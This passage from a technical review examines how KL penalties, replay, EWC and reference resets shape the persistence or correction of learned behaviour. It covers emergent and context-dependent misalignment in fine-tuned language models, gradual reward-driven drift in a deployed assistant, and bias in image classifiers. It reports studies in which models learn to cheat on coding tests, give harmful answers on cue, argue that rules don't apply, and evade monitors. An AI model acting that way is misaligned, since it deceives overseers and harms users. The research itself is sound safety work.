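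| LDIFS | 26.75 / 22.03 | 20.21 / 51.27 | 24.42 / 17.70 | 3.64 / 52.98 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.33 / 21.20 | 4.42 / 52.00 | 1.38 / 17.23 | 0.58 / 51.69 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 0.79 / 21.73 | 1.48 / 52.35 | 1.26 / 18.23 | 0.30 / 52.80 |
| Interleaving, original model's answers | 2.54 / 23.43 | 4.50 / 54.03 | 1.63 / 17.27 | 0.79 / 54.10 |

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by just over 90% on every dataset. It also made the model worse at the narrow task it was supposed to learn, reducing bad answers on the training subject by 31% to 62%. Each figure comes from a single run, and a separate listing of the legal test at the same setting gives 2.96% instead of 2.21%, so small differences between methods mean little. The large reduction in general misalignment also appeared in a model with 32 billion weights, where it fell from 40.83% to 5.83% after legal training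 and from 35.42% to 2.50% after medical training. Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of the answers with the stronger GPT-4o, which changed the absolute figures but not the ranking of the methods.

When the model trained on medical advice, the KL penalty applied only to medical examples, yet it prevented bad behaviour on other subjects. If a penalty towards a clean reference model can affect behaviour beyond the examples it applies to, a penalty computed only on skills might also help preserve a goal that the reference model already has.

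LDIFS had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. It is meant to stop fine-tuning from erasing concepts a model has learned by penalising changes in the model's internal activations, which Kaczér and colleagues measured at every fifth layer. So a technique against forgetting doesn't necessarily stabilise a disposition, but LDIFS may have been too weak here to stabilise anything. General misalignment after legal training stayed between 25% and 27% as the penalty's strength rose from 0.01 to 1, and the narrow training succeeded just as well throughout. A stronger penalty might have restrained both the misalignment and the narrow learning. The penalty on selected features in *BLOCK-EM* did prevent emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, so anchoring internal activations may still be workable.

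### Interleaved examples

Interleaving is close to replay. Kaczér and colleagues mixed general instruction-following examples, equal to 5% of the harmful data, into training. This reduced emergent misalignment about as much as the KL penalty did, and it did not weaken the narrow behaviour. For the last row of the table, they had the original model answer the added prompts, which amounts to self-generated replay from a copy not trained on the harmful data. This worked about as well as using random examples from the instruction-following dataset.

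For the most effective variant, Kaczér and colleagues compared how well the aligned model and several deliberately misaligned models predicted each candidate answer. They kept as examples the answers that the misaligned models predicted worst relative to the aligned model. None of these models had been trained on the dataset under test. Many of the top candidates were refusals, which made the trained model's answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered out the refusals.

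With random interleaving, 26.05% of the model's general answers were incoherent after security training, compared with 19.38% after plain fine-tuning and 1.79% with the KL penalty. Since an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, some of interleaving's apparent reduction in misalignment may just reflect the extra incoherent answers.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises a more serious doubt, reporting that diluting harmful data with benign data can confine the misalignment to particular contexts instead of eliminating it. The model then passes the usual general questions but misbehaves as broadly as before when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Later fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers can have the same result. Kaczér and colleagues' general questions wouldn't detect this kind of misalignment, which could plausibly be present in an interleaved model that still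 gives bad advice in half of its medical answers. *Conditional misalignment* doesn't report a test of KL penalties, so it doesn't show whether they also leave misalignment in particular contexts.

### The cost to new learning

The strength of the penalty determines how much of the training gets through. These are the percentages of misaligned answers after the 7B model trained on bad medical advice:

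| $\lambda$ | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

At $\lambda = 0.03$ the model fully learned the narrow behaviour, giving bad medical advice, while general misalignment fell by half. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the narrow training largely failed. A correction also trains a model to do something that its reference model avoids, so a developer who kept $\lambda$ at 0.3 while correcting a firmly established habit could see the correction fail in the same way.

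Kaczér and colleagues also tested for this drawback on harmless tasks. They wrote arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning. For example, when plus and times are exchanged, 4 + 2 is 8. On the three versions with redefined symbols, plain fine-tuning brought accuracy to between 30% and 38%, while with the KL penalty it stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On the version with ordinary symbols, the model scored 48.20% with the penalty and 37.00% after plain fine-tuning.

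The result was different on a more realistic task, in which the model learned to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The untrained model got no answers exactly right. Plain fine-tuning raised the share of exactly right answers to 41.60%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty raised it to 44.55%. Like the arithmetic scores, these come from single runs. Kaczér and colleagues repeated the Faroese test with five random seeds for some of their other methods, but list no repeats for the KL penalty.

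The formula may explain why the two tasks differ. The original model gives nearly all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so a model that says 8 incurs a large penalty. On a question in Faroese, where the right answer is a phrase from the text provided, the original model probably gives no wrong answer such a high probability. If so, the difficulty of a correction depends on how much probability the reference gives to the bad behavior. Correcting a reference that dismisses one customer in five would be more like learning Faroese, because it already gives the helpful reply a probability of 80%, whereas correcting one that dismisses nearly every customer would be more like learning the altered arithmetic.

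In reinforcement learning, larger KL penalties led to lower final accuracy. Kaczér and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with three random seeds per setting. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, to 87.7% with $\beta = 0.1$, and to 78.3% with $\beta = 0.3$. With $\beta = 1$, it fell to 61.3%.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a similar trade-off when a Qwen model learned malicious responses from another model's output. Plain fine-tuning left it misaligned 29.55% of the time. The strongest KL penalty reduced this to 3.57% but lowered accuracy on the intended task by 12.3 percentage points. A milder penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points but left the misalignment rate at 26.29%. A third penalty, applied only to larger movements in a monitored trait, reduced the rate to 6.45% with no loss of accuracy. However,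 developers can use it only if they already know which trait to monitor, and the difficult case for the support assistant is a goal that nobody has noticed.

Stopping training early is an alternative that needs no anchor. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined seven runs in which training on insecure code produced emergent misalignment. In five of them, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before any significant misalignment appeared, and in the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. A developer could keep the version from before the misalignment appeared. This would be less reliable in continual deployment, because each round of training resumes from the last saved version, and many short runs on similar data may add up to the long run the developer was trying to avoid.

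### What happens when the penalty ends

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, used a KL penalty to study why narrow training has broad effects. When they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They tried to confine the fault to medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up a sixth of the data, and at lower shares it learned neither behaviour well.

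This is hard to reconcile with Kaczér and colleagues' success with only 5% of added examples. The two groups used different models and benign data, and Soligo and colleagues had a different standard, aiming for no general misalignment at all. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts could also explain some of the difference in results.

Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty to train a narrowly misaligned model. They computed the penalty on questions from other subjects, which left the medical answers free to change. The model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data, the model became generally misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the protection is fragile.

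We would expect something like this from the two-action formula. The penalty doesn't change what the data reward, so as $\beta$ falls to zero, the optimum moves to whatever has the highest reward. Soligo and colleagues found that the broadly misaligned solution fits the bad medical advice better than the narrow one does, and with smaller changes to the weights. Its fit also worsens less when they add random noise to those changes. We should therefore expect training to move towards the broad solution unless something prevents it. They also found that the broad solution departs about twice as far from the original model's output probabilities as the narrow one, even on medical questions. That might explain how Kaczér and colleagues could prevent general misalignment with a penalty computed only on the training subject.

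With a weak penalty, a model could give no misaligned answers and still become misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to its weights. It had learned the general tendency to be misaligned, but too weakly for it to show in its answers. With a strong penalty, scaling up the changes produced no misalignment, so the model apparently hadn't learned this. Training on the same data without the penalty would still teach the model that tendency.

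A good test result for the support assistant in August would therefore apply only to the version trained with that penalty. If the developer later lowered $\beta$ to help the assistant learn a new product range, and training still rewarded brush-offs, the misaligned goal could form within a few updates. To make the penalty unnecessary, the developer would have to fix the reward, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls.

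Soligo and colleagues also found that when they added the penalty to a model that was already broadly misaligned, continued training eventually made its misalignment narrow. A clean reference can therefore help undo a tendency that formed without it, but some trace may remain inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that became misaligned through training on insecure code and was then trained further on correct health information. An internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" became less active but didn't return to its original level. That experiment used ordinary retraining, not KL anchoring, but it is a reason to check the model's internal features as well as its answers after a correction.

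### Anchoring to a flawed reference

All these experiments on emergent misalignment used a reference model that the researchers regarded as aligned. Searches found no experiment with an emergently misaligned reference. We can therefore only infer from the formula that a KL penalty would protect such misalignment against correction as it protects good behaviour against corruption, though three studies of other behaviours provide relevant evidence.

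Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They fine-tuned four small models on mathematics or programming and measured the side effects on 15 aspects of behaviour, including truthfulness, flattery of the user and willingness to accept shutdown. Behaviour improved about as often as it deteriorated. For two of the models, they then added a KL penalty of increasing strength. The average shift from the original behaviour fell from 4.68 percentage points without the penalty to 4.26 with $\beta = 0.05$, 3.80 with 0.1 and 2.29 with 0.5. The penalty reduced beneficial shifts as well as harmful ones.

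This agrees with the formula, but the improvements were accidental, since nobody was rewarding the models for being more truthful. A developer correcting a goal would train on it directly and could outweigh the penalty. Elcock and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the 15 aspects by an average of 1.53 points, compared with 4.96 for plain fine-tuning on the same tasks. Updating a model through reinforcement learning might therefore cause fewer goals to appear or disappear by accident.

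An older experiment did correct a fault that the reference model shared. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-2, which had learned from its training data to produce offensive text. They rewarded it for inoffensive text and penalised departures from the original GPT-2. When each model continued a prompt 25 times, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 52.0% for the original, 3.5% after training with their method, and 4.4% after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, also under a KL penalty. The text became only slightly less fluent.

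Anchoring to a toxic model therefore didn't prevent a large correction. But toxicity was already uncommon in any single continuation. If all prompts had been equally risky, the original model would have been toxic in about 2.9% of continuations and the PPO model in about 0.2%. Under the formula, that change corresponds to a reward gap of roughly $2.8\beta$, which is less than the support assistant would need to get from 20% to 1%. Toxicity is also a weak stand-in for emergent misalignment, since it is a property of single pieces of text and needn't reflect any consistent tendency in the model's behaviour.

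Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that a desirable behaviour is hard to train into a model anchored to a reference that lacks it. The model rarely produces the behaviour, so training has little to reward, and when it does, the penalty is very large. For example, if training is to raise the probability of a good reply from one in a million under the reference to one half, the penalty on that reply reaches $13.1\beta$. In tests on artificial distributions and small language models, they compressed a model, which tends to remove its rare behaviours, and then trained it towards a chosen behaviour. It earned substantially less reward than a model trained before compression. However, the compressed model was both the starting point and the reference, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the anchor.

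A direct test would not take much work, because Kaczér and colleagues already trained broadly misaligned models to select examples for interleaving. Someone could train one of these models on good advice to correct it, with a KL penalty that uses the misaligned model as the reference in some runs and the original model in others, and vary $\lambda$ as before. Both sets of runs would start from the same weights, so any difference in how much misalignment survived would come from the reference.

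## Refreshing the reference during deployment

A developer could avoid anchoring to a flawed reference by never replacing the one saved before release. But that reference becomes less suitable the longer the model is in use. Suppose the company behind the support assistant changes its refund rules in June, and the May reference gives a correct statement of the new rules a probability of 0.1%. A KL penalty towards that reference then discourages correct answers about refunds, and still does a year later. The same happens with each new product and price. As the assistant learns more of what the developer wants it to learn, more of the penalty falls on that learning, so the developer eventually has a reason to save a new reference.

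### What a refresh replaces

In KL anchoring, the developer uses a copy of the current model as the new reference. In EWC, the developer saves the current weights as the new $\theta^*$ and recomputes the Fisher information at those weights. A replay buffer refreshes whenever newer entries replace older ones, which is how drifted logs enter the buffer. With parameter isolation, the developer merges the latest adapter into the base and freezes the result.

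In the earlier EWC example, the August tickets pulled a weight from 0 towards 1, but a fixed May anchor with $F = 10$ stopped it at 0.09. If the developer instead moves the anchor to the weight's latest value every week and keeps $F$ at 10, the weight moves an eleventh of the remaining distance to 1 each week. After $n$ weeks its value is $1 - (10/11)^n$, which is 0.68 after twelve weeks.

If the developer instead keeps the old penalties and adds a new one each week, the weight stays at 0.09, because a penalty centred on the weight's current position doesn't push it. But the accumulated penalties would also make a later correction harder.

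### Twelve cycles

For KL anchoring, the exponential formula from the previous section gives the effect of repeated refreshing. Suppose the assistant brushes off 0.1% of customers with billing disputes in May, and the reward for a brush-off accidentally exceeds the reward for helping by half of $\beta$. Training to the optimum then multiplies the reference's odds of a brush-off by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

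With a fixed reference, the rate settles at about 0.16% after one cycle and stays there, because every later cycle has the same optimum. With a refresh after every cycle, each multiplication starts from the result of the last one:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{0.5t}$$

After twelve cycles the odds have grown by a factor of $e^6$, about 403, and the assistant brushes off about 29% of these customers.

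| Cycles completed | Fixed reference | Refresh every fourth cycle | Refresh every cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 0.16% | 0.27% | 5.2% |
| 12 | 0.16% | 0.45% | 29% |
| 24 | 0.16% | 2.0% | 99% |

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show more generally, in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, that after $t$ exact cycles with a refreshed reference, the probability of any answer is proportional to its original probability times $e^{tr/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Twelve cycles therefore have the same optimum as training once against the May reference with a twelfth of the penalty.

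Developers have a practical reason to reset the reference rather than keep the May reference and lower $\beta$, even though the exact calculation shows no difference between the two. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that dividing $\beta$ by the current cycle number worked better than keeping it constant, but resetting the reference worked better still. The paper's proposed explanation is that a reset keeps the model near answers that the reward model scored reliably in the previous cycle, which a weaker penalty doesn't ensure.

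The table applies equally to learning the developer wants. If a correct statement of the June refund rules starts at 0.1% and earns the same extra reward, it also reaches 29% with weekly refreshes but only 0.16% without them. The developer could offer a larger reward for improvements like this one, but only for those they have thought of.

### How far to trust the 29%

The calculation assumes that the reward stays constant, that every cycle includes billing disputes, and that training reaches the optimum each time. A constant reward is plausible until someone notices the problem. When Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, Jackson and colleagues found that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to do so never reversed. They write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not caught the change through monitoring.

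Training to the optimum is much less realistic. If the assistant sees 200 billing disputes a week and brushes off 0.1% of them, there is an 82% chance that it brushes off none in a given week. In such a week, training has no brush-off to reward. The real rate could stay near 0.1% for months before climbing.

Errors also compound from one cycle to the next. Huang and colleagues prove that training with refreshed references still approaches the highest reward at the expected pace if each cycle ends close enough to its optimum. However, the permitted error shrinks faster than the inverse square of the number of cycles. If brush-offs earn the most reward, this condition would require each of the twelve cycles to end within a KL divergence of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of the optimum. Real training is unlikely to be that exact, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the drift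 could continue even if training doesn't meet it.

Other results from Huang and colleagues are more concerning. They show that with a fixed reference, or with no penalty, training can make the best answer exponentially rarer for a long time even as the average reward rises, because the model settles on other answers that also score fairly well. Resetting the reference prevents this. In their theorem, every version of the model gives the best answer at least half as often as the original did, for most prompts. But the "best" answer is the one with the highest reward. If the reward is wrong and that answer is an exploit, resets keep it from dying out, whereas inefficient training against a fixed reference might have lost it by accident.

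Refreshing also speeds up a correction. If the developer notices the 29% rate and reverses the reward while keeping its size the same, twelve refreshed cycles bring the rate back to 0.1%. If the developer instead freezes the 29% model as the reference, the reversed reward lowers the rate only to about 20%, however long training continues.

### Reference resets in ProRL

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA documented the practice in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), part of the company's work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction-following. As training went on, the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss, and the model learned less from each update. They therefore periodically reset the reference to a recent snapshot of the model and cleared the optimizer's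 stored state. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and since revised, gives the same reason for resetting the reference and says that training against a fixed one stalls after a few hundred steps.

Liu and colleagues trained a model in eight runs. Towards the end of the first, scores on their validation problems became unstable, and when they extended that run, the score on competitive programming dropped sharply. After a reset, they resumed training with the same settings, and the scores went on improving. The finished model beat the starting model by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

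We can't tell from these overall gains how much the resets helped, because Liu and colleagues also added training data, changed the reward, and altered how many answers the model produced per problem between runs. The recovery after the first run is better evidence, but each reset also cleared the optimizer, so either that or the new reference could have caused the recovery.

The penalty was also very weak, with $\beta = 0.0001$. Under the two-action formula, a reward gap of 1 would shift the log-odds by 10,000. This figure is rough because the training algorithm rescales rewards, but with such a weak penalty, even a fixed reference would hardly have constrained the final model. The resets probably affected the speed and stability of training more than its result. They show why developers want to refresh the reference, but provide little evidence about what changes a refreshed reference allows.

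In the third run the model began to repeat its answers without stopping, and Liu and colleagues later added a penalty for this. Resetting the reference to a snapshot from that moment would have carried the repetition into the reference. They tended to reset the reference when validation scores had fallen or levelled off, which is also when a developer has most reason to inspect a snapshot before using it as the reference.

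Resets didn't let training improve the model indefinitely. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports sustained gains over more than 3,000 steps with periodic resets. But NVIDIA wrote in another post that after thousands of steps, the gains shrank and performance stagnated or began to fall.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, advises against routine refreshing. It describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while the model keeps moving away from the reference and its scores on separate tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a $\beta$ of at least 0.001, ten times NVIDIA's value. According to the guide, a refresh every hundred steps or so is safe only with an algorithm designed for a moving reference, because a refresh weakens the anchor to the original model. Instead of refreshing,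 it recommends keeping the original reference and either raising $\beta$ or stopping earlier.

The logged KL divergence also drops to zero at each refresh, so a developer who watches only that number won't see the total drift. They can avoid this by still measuring the divergence from the May model, even if the penalty no longer uses it.

### Updates from live use

NVIDIA did its resets in a laboratory, on problems whose answers a program could check. Composer's updates change the production weights, and each cycle uses billions of tokens from real users' work with the current version. In a comparison between versions, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

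Jackson and colleagues don't report using an anchor, so outsiders can't tell whether anything holds Composer to an earlier version or, if so, how often Cursor refreshes it. They say they want the training data to come from the version they are training, or one close to it, so each cycle apparently continues from the last. At the fastest pace they mention, twelve cycles take two and a half days.

They run regression tests because an update could make Composer worse than the previous version. If the tests compare each version only with the one before, small losses can pass every time and add up to a large one. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends testing each retrained model against a frozen behavioural baseline and keeping the old checkpoint so the developer can return to it. Testing against the baseline adds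 no penalty to training, so it doesn't slow learning as a fixed KL reference would. However, it can catch only behaviours that the tests cover, which may not include a brush-off in a billing dispute.

### Small steps and total drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that after six months, a model updated from live use has different weights from the ones its developer evaluated. How much this matters depends on how much its behaviour can change. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues call updates unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint the company evaluated before release, and bounded if it can't, though they treat this as a matter of degree.

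They hope that companies won't publicly release agents with unbounded updates, and think it somewhat unlikely that companies would do so if the updates were also hard to interpret. But they expect open-source versions once continual learning is common, which could pressure companies if those versions were much more capable. Companies might also keep such agents for internal use and release tested snapshots.

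A tight limit on each update isn't enough to bound the total change over many updates. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some well-known reinforcement-learning methods already constrain the divergence between one policy and the next. In the twelve-cycle example, no cycle moves the assistant by a KL divergence of more than 0.024 on billing disputes, and the twelve divergences add up to only 0.08. Yet the final assistant's divergence from the May reference is 1.39. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, can be much larger from start to finish than the sum of the steps between.

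A strict limit on each update only delays the drift. Suppose each update may change the assistant's replies to billing disputes by a divergence of at most 0.001. If every update reaches that limit in the same direction, brush-offs rise from 0.1% to half of all disputes in about 35 updates. That is eight months of weekly updates, or about a week at Composer's fastest pace. A limit of 0.01 measured from the May reference would hold brush-offs to about 0.8% permanently.

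Averaging makes a per-update limit even looser. If one ticket in a hundred is a billing dispute, an average divergence of 0.001 over all tickets allows a divergence of 0.1 on the disputes.

A developer who can't afford to keep only the May reference could penalise departures from both it and last week's model. Let $s$ be the share of the total penalty that applies to the May reference, and let $x_t$ be how far the log-odds of a brush-off have risen since May. In the example,

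$$x_{t+1} = (1-s)\,x_t + 0.5$$

which levels off at $0.5/s$. With a quarter of the penalty on the May reference, brush-offs never exceed about 0.7%. With a tenth, they can reach 13%. Any permanent share sets a limit for a given reward, but the same limit applies to correct answers that were rare in May.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the series by Subramani and colleagues, suggests limiting the agent's output instead of its weights. The updated agent writes a response, and the pre-deployment checkpoint takes over if the response's cumulative KL divergence from that checkpoint passes a threshold. Training the agent under this rule might teach it to depart from the checkpoint only where its new knowledge matters most. The post expresses uncertainty about whether this is among the most promising methods. The method would still let through a short brush-off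 that is only mildly unlikely under the checkpoint.

Choosing a reference checkpoint is harder when the model keeps changing. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) observes that many alignment techniques assume a single static base model. If the developer keeps that model as the reference for years, its knowledge becomes outdated, but if they replace it with a newer checkpoint, further drift is measured from wherever the model has already drifted.

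### Character training before redeployment

Subramani and colleagues also suggest that AI companies might require ongoing character training, which teaches a model to act on a chosen set of values. In their example, a model gets a small amount of it every day before redeployment. They cite Jackson et al. (2026) for a similar protocol. They seem very likely to mean the Composer post, which describes frequent redeployment but no character training.

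In the twelve-cycle example, character training could offset the accidental reward. Suppose each cycle adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a brush-off and character training then subtracts 0.3. After twelve cycles, the brush-off rate is 1.1% instead of 29%, and it takes thirty cycles to reach 29%. To stop the drift, character training would have to subtract the full 0.5 on billing disputes in particular.

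Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether character training withstands a reward that opposes it. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model, through reinforcement learning, for breaking the rule against harm, but only when a harmful request was rewritten as a mathematics problem. In the original model, the share of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. In the character-trained models, the share reached 60% after 60 steps and nearly matched the original model's after 120. When they kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the share still reached 65%.

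A second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of test tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, and mixing in more constitution training didn't reduce their cheating. Character training had some lasting effect, since these models still cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike the ones in training. But it also seems to have made some misbehaviour harder to detect. Monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating in code, and in the first experiment, 92% of these models' harmful answers followed reasoning about why the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

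Cheating and giving harmful answers in response to a cue are stand-ins for a misaligned goal, and the training rewarded them deliberately and strongly. Khursheed and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of training together, whereas daily character training would come last, before redeployment. Putting it last might reverse more of the damage, or it might only suppress the behaviour until the next day's updates. To settle this, an experiment would alternate the two kinds of training for many cycles and measure the behaviour before and after each round of character training.

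More character training before release may help less than expected. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent that first learns to respect a constraint and then repeatedly enters an environment that pushes it towards violating that constraint. The number of exposures before the first violation grows only with the square root of the amount of early training, so four times as much training doubles it. In small neural networks, replaying all the earlier experience prevented the shift towards violations. Without replay, the probability of a violation passed 99% after an average of 3.5 exposures to each situation.

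As with replay, the value of daily character training depends on where the examples come from. Khursheed and colleagues had the original gpt-oss-20b write answers with the constitution in its context, then kept only the answers and reasoning consistent with it. If the support assistant's developer did the same every day with the latest version of the assistant, the drifted model would be writing the examples meant to correct it. The developer could avoid this by having the May model write the examples or by keeping a fixed set.

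## Learned bias in image classifiers: the effect of more stability

Image classifiers provide the best test so far of whether a stronger anti-forgetting technique also preserves an unwanted pattern that nobody chose to protect. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, gave classifiers such a pattern, varied the strength of several techniques, and measured how far the pattern spread from one task to another. Lee, Jung and Moon (2024), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, revised the experiments for publication and added tests on satellite images and text.

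### Tasks with a built-in shortcut

The pattern in these experiments is a learned bias, in which the model relies on an irrelevant feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls this a shortcut. Lee and colleagues used three sets of images:

- Split CIFAR-100S has small photographs of 100 kinds of object, divided into ten tasks of ten classes. In the most biased tasks, 99% of the training images in five classes are in colour and 99% of those in the other five are grey, so a classifier can rule out half the answers without looking at any shapes.
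- CelebA has photographs of celebrities, and the classifier judges whether each person is young. In biased tasks, most of the young faces are women and most of the older ones are men. Every task asks the same question, but about different faces.
- Split ImageNet-100 has larger photographs, also in ten tasks of ten classes. Most of ImageNet's pictures of cartons carry a watermark, and classifiers trained on them tend to answer "carton" when they see one. The preprint counted a task as biased if it included cartons. The 2024 version instead added visual noise to the images of one class.

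For the first two sets, Lee and colleagues defined seven levels of bias, numbered 0 to 6, by the skew, the share of a class's images that fit the shortcut. The skew runs from 0.5, where colour or sex does not help predict the answer, to 0.99. The levels are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so level 2 is a skew of about 0.63 and level 4 about 0.79.

They compared the two extremes, plain fine-tuning and full freezing, with EWC, PackNet, plain experience replay (ER), Learning without Forgetting (LwF) and iCaRL. LwF works here much like KL anchoring on the new images. iCaRL is a replay method that classifies an image by comparing it with averages of stored examples. Some methods don't suit every dataset. PackNet, for instance, needs to be given the task each image belongs to, so they used it only on Split CIFAR-100S.

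### Measuring bias and stability

To measure bias, Lee and colleagues take the test images that a classifier labels correctly, flip the irrelevant feature, and calculate the share it now gets wrong, which they call the bias-flipped misclassification rate. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and 200 of those 800 get a wrong label once colour photographs turn grey and grey ones turn to colour. The rate is 200/800, or 25%, because the calculation excludes the 200 photographs it got wrong at the start.

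Even an unbiased classifier makes some errors when an image loses its colour, so a single error rate is not enough to measure bias. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each model twice, once with the bias in one of the tasks and once without it, and compared the error rates on another task that was unbiased both times. Any difference is bias that has spread between tasks. It is hard to turn a photograph of a woman into the same photograph of a man, so for CelebA they instead used the gap in accuracy between men and women, averaged over young and older people.

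Lee and colleagues based their measure of stability on forgetting minus intransigence, $F - I$. Forgetting, $F$, is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks from its best level. Intransigence, $I$, is how far the method's accuracy on each task, just after learning it, falls short of plain fine-tuning's. A low $F - I$ means the method favours stability. They varied each method's strength (the penalty in EWC, the buffer size in ER, the share of weights pruned in PackNet) and rescaled $F - I$ separately for each method. We can therefore use the scores to rank settings of the same method, but a score of 20% under EWC needn't mean the same amount of forgetting as 20% under ER.

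### Bias from the first task

In the forward test, the first task had a bias of level 0 or 6 and the second had none. After plain fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100S, the bias rate on the second task was 11.53% if the first had been biased and 10.72% if it hadn't. This gap is an average over four runs and is too small to be convincing by itself, but it agrees with *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), which found that a pretrained model's biases can survive fine-tuning on unbiased data.

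Every anti-forgetting method produced a larger gap than plain fine-tuning, and the gap mostly widened as the settings favoured stability more. This includes PackNet, so a bias in frozen weights can affect later tasks that build on them. Accuracy on the second task was similar with and without the earlier bias on Split CIFAR-100S and Split ImageNet-100, so the biased models weren't simply worse. In the EWC runs, the network's internal representations of colour and grey images also became less similar as the penalty and the first task's bias increased.

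The preprint reports the errors behind the watermark result. When the replay buffer held the whole first task, adding a watermark to images from the second task changed 16.28% of correct answers to wrong ones if the first task had included cartons, and 13.78% if it hadn't. With cartons in the first task, the model reclassified 4.02% of the images as cartons, although the second task had no cartons.

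CelebA was an exception in the preprint. Under plain fine-tuning, the bias on the second set of faces was the same whether or not the first set had been biased, so the model had apparently lost the shortcut. This is probably because both tasks required the same classification. On Split CIFAR-100S, a balanced second task has new classes, and colour merely stops being useful. On CelebA, balanced faces directly contradict the rule that men are old, which makes the second task a mild form of corrective training. The anti-forgetting methods mostly preserved more of the bias through this training than plain fine-tuning did. This result is the closest the study comes to the support assistant's situation in October.

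### Bias from the second task

When Lee and colleagues put the bias in the second task and measured it on the first, stability had the opposite effect. Plain fine-tuning spread the most bias back to the first task, and each method spread less at more stable settings. PackNet spread none, because its predictions on the first task can't change.

In the preprint, the total error rate made the watermark seem like an exception to this pattern. With a small replay buffer, watermarks caused errors on 29.36% of first-task images if the second task had included cartons and 29.44% if it hadn't. But in the first case the model labelled 5.69% of the images as cartons, so it had learned the shortcut. The totals were still similar because the model tended to choose recently learned classes whenever a watermark confused it. A developer who tracked only the total number of bad replies could similarly miss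 a new habit.

The two results match what the formulas for EWC and KL anchoring predict. The first task's bias forms before the anchor, so greater stability preserves it. The second task's bias forms after the anchor, so greater stability keeps it from spreading to the first task. But this backward test measured bias only on the first task, so the model may still have learned the shortcut on the second. Likewise, a strong May anchor might keep the assistant from using brush-offs on the kinds of ticket it already handled in May, but not from learning to use them on new kinds.

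### Longer sequences

When only the first of ten Split CIFAR-100S tasks contained a bias, the bias rate on the tenth was still mostly higher than when the first task was unbiased, despite the eight unbiased tasks in between. The gap was widest at the most stable settings.

LwF normally uses the model from just before each new task as its reference, so a sequence of tasks also tests what happens when a bias appears between two refreshes of that reference. Lee and colleagues trained models with LwF on five tasks. They left the fifth unbiased and gave up to four of the earlier tasks a bias of level 4. The bias rate on the fifth task rose with the number of biased earlier tasks, particularly at stable settings.

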